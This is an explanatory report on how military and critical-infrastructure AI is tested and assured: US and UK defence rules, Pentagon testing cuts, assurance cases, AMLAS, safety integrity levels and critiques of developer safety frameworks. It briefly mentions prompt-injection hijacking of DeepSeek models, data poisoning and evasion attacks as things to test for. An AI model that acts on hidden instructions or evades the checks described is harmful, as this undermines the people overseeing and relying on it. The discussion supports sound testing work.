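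Cooper's statement that people make the final decision and the reports that nobody checked the school properly can both be true. An officer can have full authority to reject a target but lack the time or information to know that he should. The White House figures count the targets that US forces struck, but the number that reviewers rejected, and their reasons, would be better evidence of whether the review was real.

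## What testing do defence rules require, and is it being done?

One operational test would be to plant errors in a copy of a target database and have the usual staff look for them at the pace of a campaign. US defence rules already require tests of the whole system with real users, but not for every kind of AI. The main documents, all from the Department of Defense, are *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing; Directive 3000.09 (current version 2023), on autonomous weapons; and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

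| Document | What it covers | What it calls for | Who does the work | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but not generative AI | Operational tests of the AI inside the whole system, with its users | Each service's operational test agency | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action | Realistic tests, with senior reviews before development and before fielding | The programme and its testers, then a review panel | Yes |
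| 2025 guidebook | AI systems in development, mainly machine learning | Separate measures of average and worst-case performance | Government developmental test teams | No, advice only |

### What operational testers must do

The manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires the programme manager to give the test agency access to the model's training data and technical details. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees the programmes on a special list and approves any exceptions for them.

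The strictest rules concern test data. Testers must hold back a set of data that the developers never see. This set can't contain any training data, and it must include examples unlike the training data. For a launcher detector trained on desert images, that could mean images taken in snow. The set must also allow for erroneous inputs, which could include an out-of-date label on a building.

The manual makes testing the model by itself optional but requires testing it as part of the system. Testers must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. If developers compress the model to run on smaller hardware, testers must also consider the effects. Tests of how well the system survives attack must include tampered training data and attempts to evade detection.

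The manual sets no pass mark. Each programme defines its own performance requirement, so testers could follow every procedure and still pass a detector that misses one launcher in five, if the requirement allowed it. The manual calls for statistical significance but leaves the number of trials to the test plan. The Pentagon reorganised DOT&E, which wrote the manual, in 2025, and it is unclear whether it has changed any of this since.

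### Autonomous weapons and advice for developers

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires two reviews, which the guidebook summarises. Before development starts, a panel must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or get new orders. The panel also checks that the design accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target, and that the test plans are adequate given the harm a mistake could do. Before fielding, a second review checks that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct errors.

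Software that only recommends targets to a person does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, so it doesn't trigger these reviews. But if the person approves a wrong recommendation, it can kill as many people as a wrong decision by an autonomous weapon.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026 to reflect AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), which described the 2023 version as still current. The following month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which weapons the panel reviews, so a small change in wording could matter more than a new test method.

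Programmes don't have to follow the developmental testing guidebook, but it covers stress testing better than either of the binding documents. An ordinary test plan samples points across the range of conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. The guidebook warns that this makes machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are. The vision-language models that performed better under strong glass blur than under mild blur are an example. The guidebook recommends measuring average performance with a conventional plan and looking for the worst case with a red team that uses each result to choose its next test.

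### Why a general vision-language model can fall outside the rules

None of these documents is well suited to a case where a command buys access to a general commercial vision-language model to answer questions about satellite images.

The Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, until test methods for it mature. This exclusion covers vision-language models because they write their answers. The manual is slightly inconsistent, since its guidance also includes planning for hallucinations (made-up content), which are mainly a fault of generative models. The manual was written for systems such as a launcher detector trained on labelled images. If Maven contains both kinds of model, the manual requires operational tests of the detector but not of the language model that summarises its findings. The department's general rules on operational testing may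 still cover the platform as a whole.

The guidebook also leaves most of the testing of generative AI to later editions and describes the field as "still in its infancy". Such guidance dates quickly. The guidebook was published in February 2025 and gives the size of Meta's largest Llama model as 70 billion parameters, although Meta had released one with 405 billion the previous July.

A command that chose to follow the manual would still run into difficulties. Under the manual, testers are expected to obtain the training data, the trained parameters and the training methods, but a commercial supplier may refuse to hand these over. Testers would then need images taken after the release of each new version to be sure that the model had not been trained on them.

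Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*, describes purchases in which a company offers an AI product to an agency that has not defined what it needs. Testers then have no requirement to test against. Officials also had trouble finding experts to judge how well a product performs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2026 that the agencies it examined, including the Defense Department, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. One command could therefore buy a model without learning that another had already found it unreliable.

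### Can a new model be tested within 30 days?

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Its goal is to field frontier models within 30 days of their release, and it provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The manual and the directive are department policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of them, but not the operational tests that the law requires of major programmes.

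The strategy also changed what the department means by "responsible AI", its term for safe and trustworthy AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the term now includes using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. The strategy also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. Neither requirement measures how often a model will mistake a crane carrier for a launcher. More usefully, the strategy calls for measures of how new AI affects the mission, which an operational test could supply.

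Thirty days is enough time for some serious testing. If testers already have 3,000 labelled images and each answer takes a minute to check, one person can check them all in 50 hours. If the images are independent and the model fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.1%. At half an hour per target, as in the earlier example, ten analysts could also review a test list of 1,000 targets in time. But testers who start collecting images and recruiting analysts on the day of release will probably miss the deadline. They also have to be ready to repeat the work, because if four suppliers each release a new model every three months, there will be 16 rounds of testing a year.

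Hegseth argued for speed in a January speech, saying that the risks to national security of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He had made a similar argument about weapons in general in November 2025, saying the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

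He is right that waiting can cost lives. Suppose a base faces 20 attack drones a month and its crews miss 10% of them, or two a month. A new AI detector misses only 4% in the developer's tests. If that figure holds at the base, the detector will stop 1.2 more drones a month, so a three-month operational test will let through 3.6 drones that it could have stopped. If the detector really misses 20% at the base, using it untested will let through two extra drones a month until the crews notice and switch it off. Whether to skip the test then depends on how likely the detector is to be bad, and on how soon anyone would notice (all figures are invented):

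| Time until the crews notice | Extra drones let through by a bad detector | Skipping the test is better if the chance of a bad detector is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 64% |
| 3 months | 6 | 38% |
| 12 months | 24 | 13% |

The argument for speed is therefore strongest for defensive systems whose failures are immediately obvious. It is much weaker for a target list, where mistakes may surface late or never, and most of the people they harm are not the soldiers who benefit from faster fielding. The table also compares only a full test with no test, when a two-week trial might catch most bad detectors with far less delay.

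Critics mostly argue that testing and speed are compatible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. In a letter of 21 September, senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed growing concern that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

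Testing does slow programmes down. GAO reported in December 2025 that weapons programmes had named problems found during testing as one cause of delay. But testing reveals faults that already exist, and finding them after fielding may cost more. GAO recommended involving testers earlier so that they could help speed up delivery instead of reacting to finished designs. The 2025 guidebook recommends the same for AI. Early involvement seems to me the best answer to Hegseth's argument, because it would shorten the delay without giving up the evidence. It requires enough testers to join projects early.

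### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that the law didn't require. According to Military Times, the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year.

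The table of posts by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a lower starting point than 126. Its columns add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The table may leave out posts in units that the office closed, which would explain the difference. By January 2026, the office had lost about half of its civilian posts if it started with 89, or almost two-thirds if it started with 126.

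Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8, or from 3.0 to 3.8 if the office started with 89 posts.

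Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It identified a greater risk but did not report any case in which a faulty weapon had gone undetected.

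DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive. In it, the acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that the office had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. That may be true of the programmes it still oversees, but it doesn't resolve the staff's concern about how closely they can look at each one.

These figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't show how many AI systems lost oversight. Two details in the Military Times account are more relevant to AI. First, one of the two directorates that DOT&E closed had handled policy and emerging technologies, and would have been a natural place for work on AI test methods. Second, many new systems now go through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of middle-tier efforts, but in February 2026 its oversight list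 included only 15 of the roughly 110 that were active. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. DOT&E's legal mandate doesn't explicitly cover the route, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

The services' own agencies carry out the operational tests, so testing continues even if the central office, DOT&E, is cut. DOT&E adds a check by people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon. Without that check, a service can more easily choose mild test conditions or overlook an awkward result.

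### What the October report found

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads its work on responsible AI. A 2022 plan for this work set out 64 actions, such as developing tools and processes for building AI responsibly. In April 2026, according to Military Times, 29 were still incomplete. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

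The CDAO moved down a level in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defense to sitting under the department's technology chief. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, defended the change in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had made AI more prominent and freed the office to carry out the AI strategy faster.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, whose purposes included recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ reported these answers:

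- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

Identifying risks is a good sign, because a team that has looked for risks should find some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, though some projects were at an early stage and "don't know" doesn't mean "no". The manual requires the test strategy for any system it covers to include a monitoring plan. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may therefore be working on a project that is too new to have a test strategy, falls outside the manual, or isn't following it.

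The survey is also much too small to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. If the ten projects were a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with about 7% to 65% of all projects. GAO chose the projects from selected parts of the department, so that range may be wrong.

The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the department wanted people to apply them but a memo does not have the force of an instruction. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage and define the council's role more clearly, but had done neither by 22 October.

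### Who else tests military AI?

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that runs different models through the same tests and scores them the same way. According to the defence journalist Michael Peck, the harness had to accept models from any supplier and check each new release against benchmarks for particular missions. It also had to simulate poor networks and other stress, and launch automated attacks on the models.

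The most valuable requirement was a comparison of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, much like the uplift study that CSIS recommended. The harness would also make the 30-day target more realistic, because most of the preparation would happen before a model came out. But the announcement only invited companies to submit proposals by 24 March, so it is not evidence that the harness exists or that anyone has used it to reject a model. Testing would also need labelled images and analysts, which software can't supply.

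Little is public about testing inside the intelligence agencies. The clearest public example is the NGA's accreditation scheme for imagery models. The presidential memo of June 2026 applies to intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and one of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Agencies still have to turn these goals into tests with a pass mark.

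The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It mainly checks whether models could help attackers, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2025 it also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including how easily hidden instructions could hijack them, a risk for analysts who feed captured documents to a model. A model could pass all of these tests and still be poor at reading radar images.

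Britain also divides the work between civilian and military bodies. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests frontier models much as CAISI does. A Ministry of Defence policy, JSP 936, makes the teams that buy and run a military system responsible for showing that it is safe enough. They can draw on the ministry's laboratory and safety regulators. This arrangement involves people who know the mission in testing, but it relies heavily on them to be frank about their own projects.

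NATO leaves most testing to its members. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has worked on a common standard for certifying AI rather than running tests. NATO also buys systems for its own headquarters, including a version of Maven that it acquired for its operations command in 2025. NATO could learn something about the models from American test results, but it would have to test for itself how well its staff catch errors in its own databases.

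## How do test results become a case for deployment?

An official deciding whether to field a system may have a benchmark score, a red team's findings and the results of a user trial. Each comes from testing one version of the system under particular conditions, and the official has to judge what they imply about the system in use. An assurance case sets out that judgement so others can check it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Engineers often call it a safety case when it deals only with safety.

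### Claim, argument and evidence

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance case as a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument gives the reasons for thinking the test results also hold in use. A programme can collect plenty of evidence and satisfy every procedure without anyone examining those reasons.

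Most cases also record the context of use and the assumptions behind the argument. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to a computer model of UK airspace, recommends writing assumptions down so that outsiders can judge the argument and suggest how to fill its gaps.

In this invented example, an electricity company wants a vision-language model to sort drone photographs of its power lines. Inspectors now look at every photograph and miss 10% of dangerous defects, such as cracked insulators. The model would flag photographs that seem to show damage, and an inspector would look only at those. The company claims that the model and the inspector together will miss no more dangerous defects than inspectors do now.

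The company limits its claim to daylight photographs taken with one type of camera, without rain, fog or snow, that show the types of insulator used in the test. It also fixes the model version, the wording of the question the model receives and the number of photographs each inspector reviews in a day.

The hazards are the ways in which a dangerous defect could go unrepaired. A photograph may be missing or blurred, the model may fail to flag a defect, or the inspector may dismiss a correct flag. Each step of the argument deals with one of these, apart from the last, which connects the test to next year's inspections:

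| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every tower has a usable photograph | Testers remove or blur 300 photographs and see whether the software notices | It notices all 300 |
| The model flags dangerous defects | Testers show it 1,000 defects that repair crews have confirmed | It misses 30, or 3% |
| Inspectors act on correct flags | The usual staff review 1,000 correct flags, mixed with false ones, at their normal pace | They dismiss 40, or 4% |
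| Next year's photographs and defects will resemble those in the test | None | None |

The model and the inspector together find 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.1% of the defects in usable photographs, so they miss about 7%. Allowing for the margin of error in both tests, they might miss about 9%, which is still less than the 10% missed now.

No test can support the last step, because next year's defects don't exist yet. A new make of insulator might crack in a way that none of the 1,000 test photographs shows. The engineers can give evidence for expecting little change, such as a list of the hardware on the lines, but someone still has to accept the remaining doubt. Stating that doubt in the case lets the company put a condition on its approval. For example, the approval could lapse when crews install a new type of insulator.

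### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and a team can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. The paperwork is considerable: *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applied the method to a pedestrian-detection component for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the process. (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) concerns a small component built for one task.)

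In the first stage, the team works out which safety requirements the model must meet. These come from a study of the whole system's hazards, which AMLAS requires as an input. If a person or a conventional device can catch some of the model's errors, the model's requirements can be less strict. But Hawkins and colleagues want the team to allow for automation bias before relying on a person in this way.

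The second stage turns those requirements into something testers can measure. In one of the guidance's examples, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly. For the model, this means the box it draws around a person may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The power company might require the model to flag at least 97% of cracks longer than five centimetres. The team must always set requirements for both accuracy and robustness, and should weigh errors by the harm they do, so that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 counts as worse than misreading it as 30.

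The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant to the setting, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the team building the model has to find those with no images and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

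The team collects three sets of data: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which the developers never see. Under the guidance, the verification set should test models "to breaking point", with realistic but difficult conditions. Because this set is designed to find failures, the power company would also need a representative sample to support the 3% miss rate in its case.

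In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, choose one and keep a log of their decisions. In the fifth, testers use the verification data to check the chosen model against each safety requirement. In the sixth, the model is put into the finished system and tested there, because some requirements, such as speed, depend on the hardware as well as the model.

The method fits a purpose-built detector much better than a general vision-language model from an outside supplier:

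| AMLAS stage | What the power company could do with a bought model |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | All of it, because the hazards depend on the power line and how the company uses the model |
| 2. Requirements | All of it for this one task |
| 3. Data | Collect its own verification photographs, but not inspect the data the supplier used for training |
| 4. Learning | Very little, unless the supplier shares its development records |
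| 5. Verification | All of it, with new photographs that cannot have been in the training data |
| 6. Deployment | All of it, including the drone, the software and the inspector |

Stages 3 and 4 are meant to give reasons to trust the model on cases that weren't tested. Without them, the company has to rely more on its own tests and keep its claim narrow. If the company trained the model further on its own photographs, it would have records of that training, but not of what the model learned before.

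### The American proposal and the British directive

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, proposed a way for the US Defense Department to organise assurance cases for AI. Several of them worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The top-level claim of each assurance case is that the system will do what it is meant to do, for the uses the case covers, and that it will not create unacceptable risks at any point in its life.

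The proposal has three phases. In the first, a programme describes the system and its use, breaks the main claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs. In the second, it runs tests, fixes the problems they reveal and asks reviewers to accept the case. In the third, which follows deployment, it monitors the system and reassesses it when something important changes.

For test evidence, the main advantage of a shared case is that separate offices contribute to the same argument. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may pass the robot even though a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. To support a claim that the robot moves safely under attack, someone would have to test how such an attack affects its movement. The case can also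 include existing results, so tests don't have to be repeated for each office.

The framework prescribes no test methods and sets no acceptable error rate. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case. Two programmes could therefore accept very different failure rates for similar systems. Under the framework, developers also repeat the second phase until the case is accepted. That makes sense if they fix faults each time, but repeated attempts make it more likely that a system passes by chance, so reviewers need fresh test data and a record of the earlier failures.

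The UK Ministry of Defence has gone further and issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its cover note describes many of the requirements as aims because the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

JSP 936 is more specific about tests than the American proposal. Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate, and test the system across all the conditions it was designed for, including realistic edge cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. A launcher detector designed for clear weather would therefore need a test in snow, perhaps to show that it warns the analyst instead of producing confident labels. When a team retrains a model,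 testers must check its old abilities as well as its new ones, since it can lose some while gaining others.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no line of its code corresponds to "recognise a launcher". The JSP 936 directive acknowledges this problem and allows a team to show instead that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

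A team that buys a general-purpose model usually can't do that either, because it has no access to the training. JSP 936 also requires a documented origin for all training and test data. Read literally, this would exclude a model whose supplier trained it on a vast collection of web pages and won't list them. But another paragraph accepts that commercial software is hard to assure to the same degree as custom-built software, and asks suppliers for compelling reasons why this difficulty hasn't undermined confidence in the result. Where evidence is missing, the ministry's own teams may have to produce it. If the uncertainty is still too great, they must not adopt AI for that use.

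Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes templates from a 2026 handbook by Britain's Defence AI Centre that may help make the case for deployment. A model card records a model's purpose, performance and limits, while a system card covers the risks of the whole system. These cards make gaps easier to see, but a card filled in by the supplier still needs support from independent tests. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate.

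The difficulty grows when a model can choose its own sources, use other software and remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, including that a system behaves repeatably and that old evidence remains valid. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. A power-line model that judges one photograph at a time avoids most of these problems. If the company let it search maintenance records and decide which towers to photograph next, a test on 1,000 fixed photographs would cover only part of its behaviour. Richard and colleagues think narrow claims are still possible, such as the claim that software limits prevent the agent from taking certain actions.

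### Why protective functions rarely use learned models

Power stations, refineries and railways have long used numerical safety targets. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades a protective function, such as a device that shuts down a pump when pressure gets too high, by its safety integrity level (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
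|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much they need to reduce the risk. Suppose pressure in a pipe becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the operator will tolerate a burst no more than once every 5,000 years. The shutdown device can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2% of the time, which falls within SIL 2.

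Under the zero-failure bound, supporting the SIL 4 failure rate of below 0.01% would take about 30,000 successes in a row. The standard also requires stricter development methods at each higher level, so successful tests alone are not enough to reach one. Those methods assume that engineers can specify exactly what the software should do and check that it does so. They can do this for "stop the pump above 80 bar" but not for "recognise a dangerous crack". The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

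Engineers can still use a learned model if a conventional device limits the harm it can do. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the pumps to save energy, but drives the pressure too high twice a year. If a separate shutdown device fails 0.5% of the times it is needed, a burst would happen about once in 100 years (2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year). If that is too often, the operator can fit a device that fails only 0.05% of the times it is needed, which reduces bursts to one in 1,000 years. The operator only has to show that the controller causes no more than two dangerous events a year, which is feasible with a few years of records. It would not be feasible to show by testing that the controller alone fails only once in 1,000 years.

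The calculation requires the shutdown device to have its own pressure sensor. If the controller and the shutdown device share one sensor and it sticks, the controller may raise the pressure while the device does nothing.

Backing up a vision-language model with a simple safety device is much harder. A pressure switch can detect high pressure regardless of why the controller caused it, but no simple device can determine whether an insulator is cracked or a vehicle is a launcher. The usual fallback is a person, whose error rate testers then have to measure.

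### Guidance and law for infrastructure

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. It asks operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether they need it at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate for models.

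Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the same gap. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations in any sector identify and measure risks, but leaves each to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's guide to securing operational technology covers protecting control systems from attack, but does not set how accurate an AI model in such a system must be.

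The EU AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers will then have to manage risks throughout a system's life, use relevant and representative data, keep records and design for human oversight. They will also have to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance.

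That last duty brings the Act close to an assurance case, because a developer can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the developer still chooses it and, for infrastructure, can also assess its own compliance. The power company's model seems to be a safety component, since the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The company might argue otherwise because an inspector makes the decision, but the inspector never sees the photographs that the model fails to flag.

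Suppliers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them. This would help the power company make its case but would not let it inspect the training data. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a platform used only for targeting.

### Have AI developers weakened the thresholds?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but discarded its standards. They call this "safety revisionism". A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a threshold others have already set for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used "safety case" for something that produces its own target. They say Anthropic's early policy included claims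 that a model would not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but gave no number and did not define "catastrophe". Both companies have since revised these policies.

Khlaaf and Myers West give the SIL scale as an example of a proper threshold. They trace the idea behind it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought technical experts should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers who set their own thresholds are doing both, and that talk of an arms race with China helps them justify it.

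They also reject general benchmarks as evidence for military use, since aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and would not accept a score on unrelated tasks. They consider what AI developers call "red-teaming" a poor substitute for stress testing because it does not start from the harms that could occur in a specific setting.

The argument is strong about untestable claims. A promise that a model will not "undermine" safety measures can't fail a test until someone defines what would count as undermining them. The argument is less convincing on the claim that developers have lowered military thresholds. The SIL scale measures how often a protective function fails when needed, and Khlaaf and Myers West give no established error rate for software that recommends targets. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on acceptable risks for AI. The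 problem for this use seems to be that no threshold exists, so developers may set one that suits them.

One reply is that the old thresholds suit systems with complete specifications, and could block AI that does better than current practice. JSP 936 partly supports this, stating that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and that forbidding wrong outputs in such systems could lose the benefits of AI unnecessarily. When AI replaces people or older technology, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. AMLAS likewise allows teams to use an existing system's performance as the standard.

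If a regulator required the power company to miss less than 1% of dangerous defects, the new system, which misses 7%, would fail, and the company would keep using inspectors who miss 10%. With 1,000 dangerous defects a year, the strict rule would leave about 100 undetected instead of 69.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection partly applies here too. Inspectors probably miss defects scattered across the network, while the model might miss every crack in one make of insulator. If those insulators stand in a row on one line, a storm could bring down several at once, even though the model missed fewer defects overall. The company should therefore compare the two systems on each serious hazard as well as on average.

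Comparing error rates per decision also misses changes in scale. If AI halves the share of wrong targets but lets a command strike three times as many targets, the number of wrong targets rises by 50%. This comparison works best when the new system does the same amount of the same task, and when someone has measured how well people do it now. The public evidence on Maven meets neither condition. A fixed limit on total harm would be safer for Maven, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the supplier should not set it.

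### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may look mainly for evidence that it should. Nancy Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. The best-known military example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been complete for more than a year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed serious dangers and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work.

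Khlaaf and Myers West say that engineers have long answered this criticism with "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. Whoever writes the case has to refute each one, change the case or admit the remaining doubt. One defeater for the power-line case is that repair crews confirmed all 1,000 test defects. If crews overlook a certain kind of crack, the test contains none, and the model's true miss rate is higher than the measured 3%. The company could check by examining a random sample of insulators in a laboratory.

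Defeaters improve a case, but Khlaaf and Myers West overstate how far defeaters solve the problem. An author who assumes the system is safe may write only defeaters that are easy to refute. Defeaters are still an active research topic. *Defeater Cards* (2026) discusses how to describe and manage them, and cites attempts to have language models suggest them. A model might propose an objection that the case's author missed, but someone without a stake in the project still has to decide whether the answer to it is good enough.

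*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes difficulties that independent reviewers face, drawing on discussions with people involved in certifying machinery. Objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict on the same case are hard to find. Auditors also need to understand both safety engineering and data science. And a supplier may want to hide its part of the argument to protect its intellectual property. For a general-purpose model, that could be the part most in need of review.

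Agencies can limit the bias by fixing the pass marks before testing and paying a separate team to find defeaters. They can also test reviewers with planted errors, as testers do with analysts. For example, an agency could replace one set of results in a sound assurance case with results from an older version of the model, then submit the case for review. If the reviewers approve it, their approval of other cases is weak evidence that they checked the arguments.

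## What can evidence gathered after deployment add?

After a year of inspections, the power company can check whether that year's photographs and defects resembled those in its trial, which it could not test beforehand. Data from use show the actual operational profile, which testers can only assume before deployment.

Some of this evidence is useful even when no one has verified what the images show. Suppose planners expected 10% snow and approved the earlier detector with the 4.8% overall failure rate. If the weather log then shows snow in 35% of the images, reweighting the old results raises the estimate to 11.8%. (The launcher figures in this part are all invented.) But the 30% failure rate in snow still comes from the old test. To find out whether it holds in this campaign's snow, someone has to establish what the vehicles really were.

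### Why the truth about a target is hard to get

A power company can send a crew up the tower to check a model's output, but checking can be harder in war. A vehicle may drive away, or a strike may destroy it in territory that investigators can't reach. Accounts can conflict, as they did over the men in the vehicle near Barisha. Intelligence analysts may wait years to learn what a building was for, or never find out.

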